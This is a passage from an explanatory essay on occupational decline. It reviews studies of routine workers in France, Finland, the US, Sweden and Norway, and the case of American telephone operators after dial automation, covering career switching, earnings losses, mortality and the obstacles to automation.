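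The register also provides some evidence that incumbents were not losing their jobs more often. In an average year before 1994, 13.8 per cent of routine workers left employment, compared with 9.6 per cent afterwards. Hiring weakened, however, with the share of non-employed people who were in routine work a year later falling from 22.5 to 16.4 per cent. Cerina and colleagues conclude that the burden fell on new entrants with little education, and that incumbents kept moving up at a steady rate.

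However, many of these "entrants" were not new to work. After 1994, about 77 per cent of people who entered employment from non-employment were returning to work, and most of the rest had just turned 25, the youngest age in the sample. As in the United States, some of the people who were no longer being hired as clerks had presumably been clerks before.

### The US evidence on hiring

In *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2020), the published version of their study of US worker flows, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues attribute the decline in routine jobs mainly to lower hiring from non-employment rather than to more routine workers leaving employment. In the 2014 version, they calculated that lower hiring and a small rise in the rate at which routine workers left the labour force together explain nearly two-thirds of the fall in routine jobs per head.

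The rate at which unemployed routine workers returned to their old kind of job fell especially sharply. The same researchers report in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that the monthly rate for routine manual workers dropped from 23.1 per cent before the decline to 13.9 per cent in 2009–12. For routine cognitive workers it halved, from 15.8 to 7.9 per cent. The rates for non-routine workers fell by only about three percentage points, so the weak economy after the 2007–09 recession is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

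The likelihood of entering routine work fell most among people aged 16 to 34. Cortes and colleagues calculate that changes in the make-up of the population, such as ageing and longer schooling, account for at most 30 per cent of the decline in routine manual jobs and less than 10 per cent of the decline in routine cognitive jobs.

This is strong evidence that hiring changed, but it doesn't rule out a large role for switching. Direct moves between occupations, which the main calculations omit, might account for some of the remaining third. If clerks had always become managers at the same rate, even a large flow of clerks into management would explain none of the decline under this method.

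### Why the studies disagree

The French study reaches both conclusions from one set of data, so much of the disagreement must come from method. Finland's formula measures switching over a period, whereas the US calculations estimate what would have happened if earlier rates had continued.

The studies also measure decline differently, with the French and Finnish figures given as shares of employment and the US figures as shares of the population. In France, the routine share of employment fell by 16 points, while the share of all people aged 25 to 64 in routine jobs fell by about 6, from 46.6 to around 40 per cent. More people, especially women, were in work by 2021, and much of the growth was in non-routine jobs. The fall in the French employment share therefore overstates how far routine jobs declined relative to the population.

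How much occupational switching a study finds also depends on the time between observations. Suppose a typist loses her job in January, looks for work until April and then becomes a cleaner. Monthly US data record a move into unemployment, then a hire from unemployment. The French register, which assigns each person one main occupation a year, records a direct move between jobs. The Finnish data record a switch after five years. Longer gaps can also hide switches. Someone who becomes a clerk at 22 and a manager at 30 may never appear as a clerk if the two observations are twenty years apart.

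The broader the occupational groups a study uses, the more switching it misses. The Finnish routine manual group contains 39 occupations, so a printer who becomes a machine operator probably counts as having stayed in the same group. Switching out of a single occupation such as typesetting is therefore probably more common than these studies report. The studies also group occupations differently. Shop assistants belong to the manual group in the French study but to the routine cognitive group in the US study. A shop assistant who becomes an office clerk therefore enters routine work in the French study but stays in it in the US study.

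Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between countries. Maczulskij suggests that Finland's high level of education or its labour-market policies could have helped routine workers move, but doesn't test either explanation. The studies don't share a common method, so it is hard to say how much the countries differ.

### Training, nearby jobs and pay

None of these studies shows how many switchers had trained for their new work. The 2 per cent of Finnish routine workers who were studying five years later can't be used to estimate this, since the figure excludes anyone who had already finished a course and includes people who may never change occupation. Maczulskij found that routine workers with higher education were 13.5 percentage points more likely to move into abstract work than those with only primary education, but they had that education before the move, so it isn't evidence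 of retraining. The French study records one level of education per person and can't date any course they took. Neither study records training on the job.

The number of workers who moved to a nearby job without training is also unknown, though many upward moves look like promotions. In France, the most common move between detailed occupations from routine to abstract work was from intermediate administrative jobs into management, and about three-quarters of the net upward flow came from clerical and supervisory work. Earlier Finnish research cited by Maczulskij found that the shift from routine to abstract work happened mainly within firms. This is also consistent with promotion, although firms could have hired new managers while clerks left.

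A degree helped French workers move up from routine to abstract work but was not essential. On average, 3.3 per cent of routine workers made this move each year. Graduates were 9.7 percentage points more likely to do so than similar non-graduates, and women were 2.2 points less likely than similar men. Each extra year in an occupation lowered the chance by about 0.3 points. Still, Cerina and colleagues found that people without a degree made up 76 per cent of the net upward flow, because the large majority of routine workers had no degree.

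In an average year between 1994 and 2021, 3.1 per cent of French routine workers moved up into abstract work and 2.7 per cent moved down into manual work, the lowest-paid group. Slightly more workers moved from manual to routine work than the reverse. Cerina and colleagues conclude from this net flow that displacement into manual work is absent in France. That conclusion is too strong for individual workers, because a clerk who becomes a cleaner gains nothing when a shop assistant becomes a clerk.

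Moves after time out of employment were less favourable. Among French routine workers who were not employed one year but were the next, about 74 per cent returned to routine work, 18 per cent went into manual work and 8 per cent into abstract work. In Finland, upward moves outnumbered downward ones by almost four to one among routine cognitive workers, but only by two to one among routine manual workers. *Where do workers from declining routine jobs go and does migration matter?*, another study of the Finnish population, found that moving to urban and highly industrialised regions seemed to reduce the losses. In the United States before the 2007–09 recession, unemployed routine manual workers increasingly found clerical jobs, which were also in decline, or low-paid service jobs.

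A move to a lower-paid group isn't necessarily a pay cut. French drivers belong to the manual group, but in 2019 they earned more on average than unskilled factory workers, who belong to the routine group. A factory worker who became a driver would count as moving down even if the new job paid better. These studies don't report how many switchers earned less than before.

Other research suggests that switchers differed from one another before they moved. According to Cerina and colleagues, a 2016 study by Cortes followed American workers over time and found that the routine workers who moved up into abstract jobs had been among the best paid, while those who moved into manual jobs had been among the worst paid. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, compared workers by how much they would lose by switching to their best alternative occupation.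 Those who would lose little were the most likely to leave routine work, and their pay then grew about as fast as that of similar workers who had started in non-routine jobs. Those who would lose a lot mostly stayed, and their pay grew more slowly.

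## The view that decline runs through lost work and pay

Ek's specialised workers mostly stayed in routine jobs, and their pay fell behind. On a third view of decline, this is the usual outcome for incumbents, or even one of the milder ones. They are too young to wait for retirement and can't find other work that pays as well, so they lose earnings, spend time out of work or become ill. Miners after a pit closure and switchboard operators after automatic dialling are the familiar examples.

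Researchers have tested this view in Sweden, Norway and the United States by comparing people in declining occupations with similar people whose occupations did not decline. They followed both groups for decades, including those who stopped working. Without such a comparison, low pay among former typists, for example, would not prove the view, since typists might have earned little anyway.

### Swedish workers, 1985–2013

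Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed 877,324 people who were working in Sweden in 1985 and were then aged 25 to 36. They added up each person's earnings and years in work from 1986 to 2013, and estimated

*outcome = β × (1 if the person's 1985 occupation later declined, otherwise 0) + controls + error*

where β is the average gap between people in declining occupations and comparable people elsewhere.

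Edin and colleagues measured decline with US data because Sweden recorded about 1,400 occupations in 1985 but far fewer from the 1990s, when it tended to merge shrinking occupations with larger ones. US handbooks still listed typists separately from secretaries, and the number of typists fell sharply while the number of secretaries grew. The researchers matched the Swedish occupations to American ones and counted an occupation as declining if its US employment fell by more than 25 per cent between 1984 and 2016. About 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in such occupations in 1985, including typists, office telephone operators and seamstresses. By 2013, Swedish employment in these occupations had fallen by 20 to 33 per cent relative to other occupations, depending on the controls.

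The US data also include the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast for each occupation from its 1986–87 handbook, in five grades from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". If people could see in 1985 that an occupation would decline, those who were still in it might have differed from other workers. By controlling for these forecasts, and for each occupation's size and past growth in Sweden, Edin and colleagues came closer to isolating unexpected declines.

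| | Average | Gap, individual controls | Gap, full controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years employed | 23.4 | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| Total earnings (thousand kronor, 2014 prices) | 6,926 | −347 | −126 |
| In the same occupation in 2013 | 29% | −11 points | −4.5 points |

The individual controls are sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. The full controls add the forecasts, the usual path of earnings in each occupation, and broad groups of occupations and industries. Across the two sets of controls, the average loss of earnings was between 2 and 5 per cent, and the average loss of working time was between two and six months over 28 years. With full controls, the loss of working time is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

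The full controls remove more of the other differences between workers, but they also compare more similar occupations, so the difference in decline is smaller (20 per cent instead of 33). With either set of controls, a 10 per cent fall in an occupation's relative employment went with about 1 per cent lower earnings.

Edin and colleagues regard 5 per cent as an upper limit on the average loss. They measure the loss against a comparison group that probably gained from the same technological change, since real pay rose in every combination of age, sex and education they examined. However, people leaving declining occupations may have crowded into similar ones and held down pay there, which would make the estimate too low. When Edin and colleagues dropped the groups that mixed declining and non-declining occupations, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 per cent.

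### The lowest-paid in each occupation

Edin and colleagues also ranked workers by their 1985 earnings within their occupation. The table gives the estimated gap for each third of the ranking, first with individual controls and then with full controls.

| Position within the occupation | Years employed | Total earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid third | −1.44 / −1.16 | −665 / −448 |
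| Middle third | −0.32 / −0.03 | −323 / −98 |
| Highest-paid third | +0.22 / +0.52 | −91 / +137 |

The lowest-paid third lost between 8 and 11 per cent of their earnings and more than a year of work, while the highest-paid third lost little or nothing.

A simple theory of job choice predicts the opposite. If typing pay falls and typists can freely become cashiers, bad typists lose little by moving, while the best typists lose more because few of them would also be the best cashiers. Edin and colleagues can explain their result only by assuming that changing jobs takes time, and takes longest for people who would also be bad at the new job. People who chose typing despite being bad at it would probably be bad cashiers too, so they face a long search and then low pay.

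Dismissals may also matter. The lowest-paid and highest-paid workers were less likely than the middle third to be in the same occupation in 2013, although the result for the highest-paid is imprecise. Edin and colleagues suggest that low earners left when they lost their jobs, while high earners left by choice. This is plausible, but the study has no data on why workers left. The evidence that low earners left more often is also weaker when the ranking adjusts for sex, age and county.

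Among people who had jobs in 2013, those who had stayed in a declining occupation did not do significantly worse than those who had left, and this was also true of the lowest-paid third. A high rate of switching therefore doesn't show that switchers escaped the losses.

### Unemployment, retraining and early retirement

The Swedish employment service recorded days of unemployment and of state-run retraining from 1992. With full controls, the lowest-paid third of workers in declining occupations spent 63 more days unemployed than similar workers in other occupations, or 20 per cent of their average. They also spent ten more days in retraining, or 29 per cent of the average.

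Across all workers, occupational decline raised the chance of ever taking a state-run course by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, from a base of roughly 13 per cent. It lowered the chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 by 4.5 to 11 points. Even if every additional trainee went on to change occupation, these courses would account for only about a third of the additional departures. The figures exclude private courses and employer training.

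Unemployment accounts for about a third of the average loss of working time, and retraining for just under a tenth. For the lowest-paid third, the two together account for only 22 per cent. The rest may be private training, job search without benefits or time outside the labour force.

The main sample provides little evidence about ordinary retirement because its members were 53 to 64 years old in 2013, below the usual retirement age of 65. Edin and colleagues chose this age group so that they could follow people through their working lives, but the choice excludes the older incumbents whose retirement is central to the first account.

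Among older workers in declining occupations, those aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost four to eight months of work compared with others of the same age, about half of it because they retired slightly earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost much less, probably because many had retired before most of the decline took place. This is consistent with the view that the oldest incumbents can wait until they retire. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from retirement, because it measures only the difference between the two groups, and both were retiring.

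### Norway and the United States

In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway*, Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to a more recent period. They followed 1.1 million employees, aged 22 to 45 in 2007, until 2024. They counted an occupation as declining if its workforce in Norway fell by at least 25 per cent. The number of library and mail clerks fell by 74 per cent, operators of printing and related machines by 61 per cent, and secretaries and keyboard clerks by 45 per cent.

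People who began in occupations that declined worked about 0.4 fewer years, but the gap almost disappears after controls for age, sex, education, immigrant background and starting pay. With the full set of controls, their cumulative earnings relative to starting earnings were 4.7 per cent lower.

That percentage does not mean that annual pay fell 4.7 per cent below its 2007 level. For each person, Barth and colleagues calculated

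*earnings ratio = total real earnings, 2007–2024 ÷ real earnings in 2007*

Someone who earned 400,000 kroner in 2007 and 8 million over the whole period has a ratio of 20. Starting in a declining occupation lowered the ratio by an estimated 1.2, which for this person is 480,000 kroner, or a little over one year's starting pay. That drop is 4.7 per cent of the average ratio, so the average must have been about 26. It can exceed the 18 years of the study because real pay rose and some people were students with low earnings in 2007.

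The estimate has a standard error of 0.7, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The loss in kroner is more precisely estimated, at about 1.0 million with a standard error of 0.3 million. Workers in the slowest-growing quarter of occupations earned an average of 377,000 kroner in 2007, in the same 2022 prices, so a loss of 1.0 million is more than two and a half years of their starting pay. The two measures probably differ because the ratio gives great weight to people who started with very low earnings. "One year's pay" may therefore understate the loss for workers who were already established in 2007.

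The finding that people lost almost no employment also doesn't rule out large cuts in hours. The Norwegian study counts people as employed if they earned more than about $4,800 a year from their main occupation, so someone whose hours fell to one day a week could still count as fully employed.

In Sweden, the loss over 28 years was 1.1 to 2.1 years of starting pay, based on each person's predicted starting pay because actual first-year earnings can be unusually low. A companion study, *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026), followed more than 2.4 million workers from 2000 to 2020. Those who began in an occupation that shrank by at least 25 per cent earned about 5 per cent less in total, despite working slightly more quarters. In Norway and the United States, the average loss therefore came mainly from lower pay rather than long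 periods without work. In the American study, the growth or decline of a household head's occupation was also much less closely connected with the occupations their children later entered, which fits the view that new cohorts adjust more easily than incumbents.

### Illness and early death

Workers in declining occupations may lose more than income. In *Mortality, morbidity, and occupational decline*, Hernnäs (2026) studied deaths among almost the same group of young Swedish workers and found that those in declining occupations had a higher risk of dying early. The increase was equal to 6 to 19 per cent of average mortality.

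The two ends of that range measure different effects. According to a 2024 version of the study, 5.8 per cent of the group died between 1986 and 2015. With full controls, the death rate was 0.32 percentage points higher among people whose occupations had declined in the United States, or about three extra deaths per thousand workers over 30 years. But not all of those occupations declined in Sweden. Workers in them were only 30 percentage points more likely than others to see their occupation decline there, so Hernnäs divided 0.32 by 0.30 and estimated an effect of about 1.1 points for workers whose occupations declined in both countries. This calculation assumes that decline in the United States affected Swedish workers' health only through decline in Sweden.

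For women, the clearest increase was in deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide, which rose by 0.20 percentage points from an average of 0.52 per cent. Men had more deaths from cardiovascular disease, but this result is less precise. The risk of death seemed to rise most among the lowest-paid in each occupation. People in declining occupations spent about 5 per cent more days in hospital and were more likely to receive medication for mental health problems or for alcohol and drug abuse, but they did not take more long-term sick leave.

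Hernnäs calculates that a greater risk of being out of work accounts for only about a quarter of the difference in mortality, while higher death rates among people still working account for about 65 per cent, so these results don't show that job loss caused most of the extra deaths. However, these shares refer to the raw difference of 1.63 points, and about four-fifths of that difference disappears with full controls. Much of the raw difference is therefore due to the kinds of people and jobs in declining occupations rather than to the decline itself.

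Hernnäs tested whether these jobs had always been less healthy by looking at people who held them in 1960. They were no more likely to die between 1961 and 1985 than other workers, and with controls, the men were less likely to die. That makes a long-standing health hazard less likely, but it also shows that the controls didn't make the two groups fully comparable in this earlier period, for which Hernnäs had no income data.

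### Small averages and large individual losses

Edin and colleagues conclude that most workers coped well, and the evidence supports this for Swedish workers in the middle and at the top of their occupations. Average losses were smaller than those after mass layoffs, which they put at 4 to 6 per cent of annual earnings in Sweden and 7 to 14 per cent in the United States. They think this is probably because gradual decline leaves time for retirement, reduced hiring and ordinary job changes.

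But studies of layoffs average losses across people who lost their jobs, whereas these studies average them across everyone who began in the occupation. If a quarter of typists lost 12 per cent of their earnings and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be 3 per cent. The third account is therefore wrong about the typical Swedish incumbent but at least partly right about the lowest-paid third, who lost several times as much as the middle third with full controls.

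The Swedish results also come from a slow decline, a relative fall of 20 to 33 per cent over 28 years, or about 1 per cent a year, whereas the number of teamsters halved in ten years. Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster and worsen job prospects generally, leaving displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to. Some US workers may already have this problem. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* reports that people in declining occupations with high exposure to AI were 5.2 times more likely to move to another declining occupation than to a growing one. That doesn't establish that AI caused the pattern, because clerks often move to other clerical jobs, many of which were already in decline.

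Edin and colleagues point out that the declines they studied largely spared the most skilled occupations. Professionals often have highly specific skills, and some earn more than they could in any other job, so they may have more to lose if their occupations decline. Low earners suffered considerable losses even in Sweden, which spends heavily on helping people find new work. The figures are for earnings before tax and benefits, so they don't show how much of the loss the state made up.

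## Switchboard operators and the role of ordinary turnover

Gradual decline leaves time for ordinary departures, but in some occupations people leave so fast that even a sudden loss of jobs might not require dismissals. If 40 per cent of workers resign every year, an employer can halve the workforce in under a year and a half by not replacing them. American telephone operators are a good test of whether such an occupation can disappear without harming the people who work in it. Managers at AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, put operator turnover at up to 40 per cent a year, and automatic equipment took over most of the operators' work one city at a time.

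### Manual switching and the dial

In a manual system, every telephone line in a neighbourhood ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, where an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a jack. The work became harder as the network grew, because *N* subscribers have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. In large cities, a call often had to pass through more than one operator.

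AT&T hired almost only young, white, American-born women as switchboard operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that operators made up about 4 per cent of all working women in this group in 1920. The job was tiring, but it paid better than factory work and about as well as typing or stenography.

With a dial telephone, callers make local connections themselves. Turning the dial sends electrical pulses that move switches at the exchange to connect the right line. A company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dial service, but the change from manual service, known as the cutover, took only a few minutes. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and companies preferred experienced women for this work.

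The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932), in "The Dial Telephone and Unemployment", estimated that full conversion removed about two-thirds of operators' jobs. One exchange had 288 operators in 1925 and 124 in 1930. Calls grew by a fifth over those years, so a manual exchange would have needed about 345 operators by 1930. Compared with that figure, the loss was 221 jobs, or 64 per cent.

| Year | Dial telephones | Experienced operators | Operators in training |
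|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0 | 214 | 74 |
| 1926 | 0 | 244 | 35 |
| 1927 | 20,880 | 186 | 1 |
| 1928 | 22,173 | 157 | 0 |
| 1929 | 22,945 | 123 | 6 |
| 1930 | 22,450 | 120 | 4 |

The company had already cut back training before the cutover and almost stopped it afterwards. The number of experienced operators then fell by 16 to 24 per cent a year for three years. With turnover near 40 per cent, the company could have made these reductions without dismissing anyone, though the figures don't show whether it did. Companies also commonly hired temporary operators before a cutover, and these women had no claim to a job after it.

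According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the dial directly caused little unemployment before 1929, because surplus operators resigned, transferred to other exchanges or found work elsewhere. New Zealand's Post Office made a similar claim about its own exchanges. According to an article in Papers Past, an archive of the country's newspapers, planned transfers spared operators any hardship, though an expanding business also helped greatly.

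Relying on turnover stopped working in the Depression. One American exchange that converted after 1929 had more surplus operators than resignations and transfers could absorb, and kept many of them on part-time. In November 1931, an official at another company promised jobs to all regular operators at a coming cutover, but not to temporary staff, and warned that some regular operators might have to work part-time. People are less likely to resign when other jobs are scarce, so turnover rates from the 1920s are a poor guide to how many operators an employer could expect to leave in 1931.

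### Young women after the cutover

To measure the effects across the country, Feigenbaum and Gross collected cutover dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because companies usually converted a city of that size all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. Using complete census returns for 1910 to 1940, they estimated

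*outcome = β × (1 if the city has had its cutover, otherwise 0) + city effect + year effect + controls for city size + error*

The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes national trends. So β is the difference between the change in cities that had converted and the change over the same years in cities that had not. Larger cities tended to convert first, but the exact timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not convert until 1939.

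After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent. Women aged 16 to 25 in one census are mostly different people from those in the next, so this result compares successive cohorts and does not show what happened to the women who were operators at the time of the cutover.

The later cohorts were just as likely to have jobs. The share of all young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share in any work rose by 0.03 points. The estimate for any work has a standard error of 0.43 points, so the plausible range runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The study therefore can't quite rule out that the share in any work fell by as much as the share working as operators.

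Growth in other occupations makes that unlikely. The table gives changes in percentage points of all young, white, American-born women in work.

| | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
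| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that if the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each one's size, secretarial work would have gained about 0.18 points and restaurant work 0.06 points, for the two age groups together. The shares would have risen by the same amounts if these women had not worked at all, because the total number of working women would have been smaller. The actual increases were about 0.5 and 0.8 points, respectively. However, these are the occupations that grew, and nobody can identify which waitresses would otherwise have become operators.

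The replacement jobs did not always pay as well. Women in their early twenties moved mostly towards secretarial work, which paid about as much as switchboard work, while teenagers moved mostly towards restaurant work, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross scored each occupation by the median pay of women in it in 1940. After a cutover, the average score fell by 1.9 per cent for working women aged 16 to 20 and hardly changed for those aged 21 to 25.

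### Where the clerical jobs came from

The dial itself can't have created many jobs for young women. Most of the technicians who maintained the new switches were men, and young women did not get more of the other jobs at telephone companies. Dial service often cost customers more and saved businesses less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so it probably didn't make those businesses productive enough to hire many more typists.

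Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women got jobs only by accepting lower pay or pushing other people out. Wages in the 1940 census were not systematically lower after cutovers, and young white women's share of the growing occupations did not rise. But 1940 was the first census to record wages, so the wage comparison uses a single year, and it can't rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

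Feigenbaum and Gross prefer an explanation based on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which firms find new uses for workers whom automation makes available. To test it, they looked for occupations spreading into new industries, such as doctors hiring stenographers to take patients' notes. They counted an industry as new for an occupation if no one in that city had held that occupation in the industry up to 1900. Most of the growth in secretarial work after cutovers was in such industries. They found no similar pattern for waitresses or the other growing occupations.

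This is good evidence that clerical work spread, but weaker evidence that the cutovers prompted firms to invent new work. Typing in an industry that hired its first typist in 1905 counts as new work in 1940, and typing was spreading across the whole economy. In 1910, 63 per cent of secretarial workers were in five industries, compared with 46 per cent in 1940. Comparing cities removes the national part of that trend, but firms may still have been adopting an established practice that a shortage of suitable women had held back. Feigenbaum and Gross themselves suggest that lawyers and doctors may have wanted stenographers before the cutover but had to compete with the telephone company for them.

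Recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment fell after cutovers in the cities that suffered most in the early Depression, and displacement was a greater problem in manufacturing cities, where most industrial jobs went to men. Later cohorts adapted well where other employers were looking for young women, as they were in much, but not all, of the United States between 1910 and 1940.

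### Finding operators in family trees

Following the incumbents is harder because most women changed their surname when they married. An operator listed as Mary Smith in 1920 might appear as Mary Jones in 1930, with nothing in the census to connect the two. Feigenbaum and Gross linked the records using FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' pages. They found just over a third of the operators there, and about half of those had a record from the next census. This let them follow 16,253 women from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

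They compared each operator with working women from the same neighbourhood who were within five years of her age and matched her in race, birthplace, marital status and whether she had children. They then estimated

*outcome ten years later = β₁ × (operator in a city with a cutover) + β₂ × (operator) + controls + error*

where β₂ is the usual difference between operators and similar women, and β₁ is the additional difference in cities that had a cutover during the decade.

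Women without descendants are probably less likely to appear in a family tree. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to link, but they could use only what the first census recorded. They could not distinguish a single 22-year-old in 1920 who would never have children from one who would later have four. If childless women were also more likely to remain operators, the sample contains too few career operators and may understate the average effect. However, women in cities with cutovers were no more or less likely to be linked, and the results were similar for women whose marital status did not change.

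In cities without a cutover to dial, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than the matched women to be operators ten years later. A cutover reduced this gap by 8 points, or one-third. So for every 100 incumbents, about eight fewer were still operators ten years later because of the dial, while roughly three-quarters would have left anyway.

The 24 points also show that an annual turnover figure can mislead. If every operator had the same 40 per cent chance of leaving each year, only six in 1,000 would remain after ten years. For 24 per cent to remain, the chance of leaving would have to be about 13 per cent a year. The 40 per cent figure was a maximum, and some women left and came back, but the likely explanation is still that many operators stayed for only a few months while others made a career of it, and high turnover among the first group did not help the second.

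### Incumbents by age

The next table groups the incumbents by their age at the first census. All figures are in percentage points. The row for other occupations is the change in employment minus the other moves.

| Ten years later | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' usual excess chance of still being operators | 16.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 |
| Effect of a cutover on: | | | |
| Being an operator for a telephone company | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
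| Having another job at a telephone company | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Being an operator in another industry | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Having any other occupation | +0.3 | +3.5 | +1.7 |
| Being in work at all | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |

The loss of operators' jobs was largest among women of 26 and over, because more of them would otherwise have stayed. In each age group, the loss was about 30 per cent of those who would ordinarily have stayed, so an older operator who wanted to stay was apparently no more likely to lose her job than a younger one.

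Older women also had more trouble finding other work. Their employment fell by about 7 points, or between half and three-fifths of their loss of operators' jobs, depending on the version of the estimate. Employment fell less among younger women, and those estimates are less certain. Few women of any age moved to the nearest alternatives, which were other jobs at a telephone company or private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices. The remainders are rough, and for the oldest group the other version of the estimate gives a remainder of 4.8 points instead of 1.7.

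Among women who were still working, a cutover raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation than before by about 10 percentage points. The increase was largest, at 12 to 19 points, for those aged 21 to 25. Ten years later, operators in cities without a cutover worked in occupations that paid about 8 per cent more than matched women's occupations. A cutover removed about 5.6 points of that advantage, leaving former operators only slightly ahead of the matched women. These figures use the typical pay of each occupation, so they do not capture pay cuts for women who stayed in the same occupation.

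Feigenbaum and Gross also found that incumbents were somewhat more likely to move away after cutovers, mainly women over 20, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

Two censuses ten years apart can't show short-term harm. A woman who lost her job in 1926, looked for work for six months and married in 1928 looks the same in the 1930 census as one who resigned to get married. Some short-term evidence comes from a survey by Ethel Best for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, published in 1933. As Feigenbaum and Gross report, Best asked 78 displaced operators in two cities what they were doing a year later. Eighteen were back with the telephone company, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs in other industries. Of the 33, ten worked in shops, eight in offices, seven on private switchboards and four in factories. The others included waitresses, nurses and beauticians.

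In all, 51 of the 78 women, or 65 per cent, had a known job after a year. Many had been unemployed in the meantime and then earned less than before. Twenty-five of them were back with a telephone company or on a private switchboard, a much larger proportion than the census results suggest. The two sources measure different things, because Best surveyed only women who had lost their jobs, and many of them might have married or left work over the following nine years. Seventy-eight women in two cities during the Depression can't represent all displaced operators, but the survey shows that some incumbents suffered losses that a ten-year comparison would miss.

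### A growing occupation with disappearing jobs

The national number of operators kept growing until about 1930, even as cutovers eliminated most operators' jobs in one city after another. The table uses Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at telephone companies | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
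| White, American-born women aged 16–25 | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| White, American-born women aged 26 and over | 11,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |
| Share of operators who were married | 8% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Operators in other industries | 2,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

Between 1921 and 1930, calls handled by AT&T's regional companies rose by 80 per cent, while the number of operators rose by 22 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated that the companies would have needed another 69,421 operators in 1930 if each operator had handled only as many calls as in 1921. The companies never created those jobs, so no operator lost one. The dial was not responsible for all of them, because operators had also become faster at manual work, for example by no longer repeating every number back to the caller.

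In the 1930s the total number of operators fell by only 16 per cent, but the number of young women fell by about 60 per cent and the number of older women rose by half. The usual way into the occupation had largely closed, though a national count would show only a mild decline. Ageing incumbents alone probably can't explain the growth in older operators. If women had stayed at the rates found in smaller cities without cutovers, the 1930 workforce would have supplied only about half of the older operators of 1940. The Depression may have kept more women in their jobs, but others must have joined or returned after 25, much as older men took up driving horses when trucks were replacing horses.

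Employment later recovered. ETHW's *Telephone Operators* puts the peak in the late 1940s, when AT&T had more than 350,000 operators, although the census may define operators differently. By 2025 the United States had about 3,500 telephone operators.

### Why automation took until 1978

The first commercial automatic telephone exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but AT&T did not adopt automatic switching until 1919, when it installed its first dial telephones. It had dial service on 32 per cent of its telephones in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. It replaced its last manual local exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

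AT&T delayed automatic switching before 1919 partly because of the service it wanted to offer. According to a history by the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional branches, AT&T's managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do the work of dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, add that the company had grown up around manual switching. Its equipment, prices, billing and customer service all depended on an operator handling each call, so replacing operators meant changing many of these at once.

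After 1919, the main obstacle to automatic switching was the small size of many local markets. Manual switching became disproportionately expensive in big cities, but not in small towns, because the number of possible connections grew so quickly. AT&T's engineers therefore recommended the dial in 1917 for large cities with several exchanges, and manual operation elsewhere. Smaller places adopted the dial as the equipment improved and their networks grew. The Depression and the Second World War, when copper was scarce, interrupted the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider both interruptions too short to explain a delay of six decades.

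Very small exchanges were sometimes an exception. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock required three women working eight-hour shifts, however few calls they handled. By April 1931, independent companies had installed dial equipment in 211 exchanges with fewer than 500 lines.

Because the national transition was slow, young women had time to choose other work and AT&T could transfer staff to other exchanges. An experienced operator in Lawrence who couldn't leave the city benefited much less. She might have two or three years' warning before most of the local jobs disappeared at once.

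### Marriage in place of retirement

The first account of decline fits well for women who had not yet started work. Telephone companies stopped recruiting, and new cohorts went into offices and restaurants instead, though the youngest often had to accept lower-paid work. Falling demand for operators caused this drop in entry, whereas in the early decline of the teamsters, young men seem to have avoided the job while employers still wanted them.

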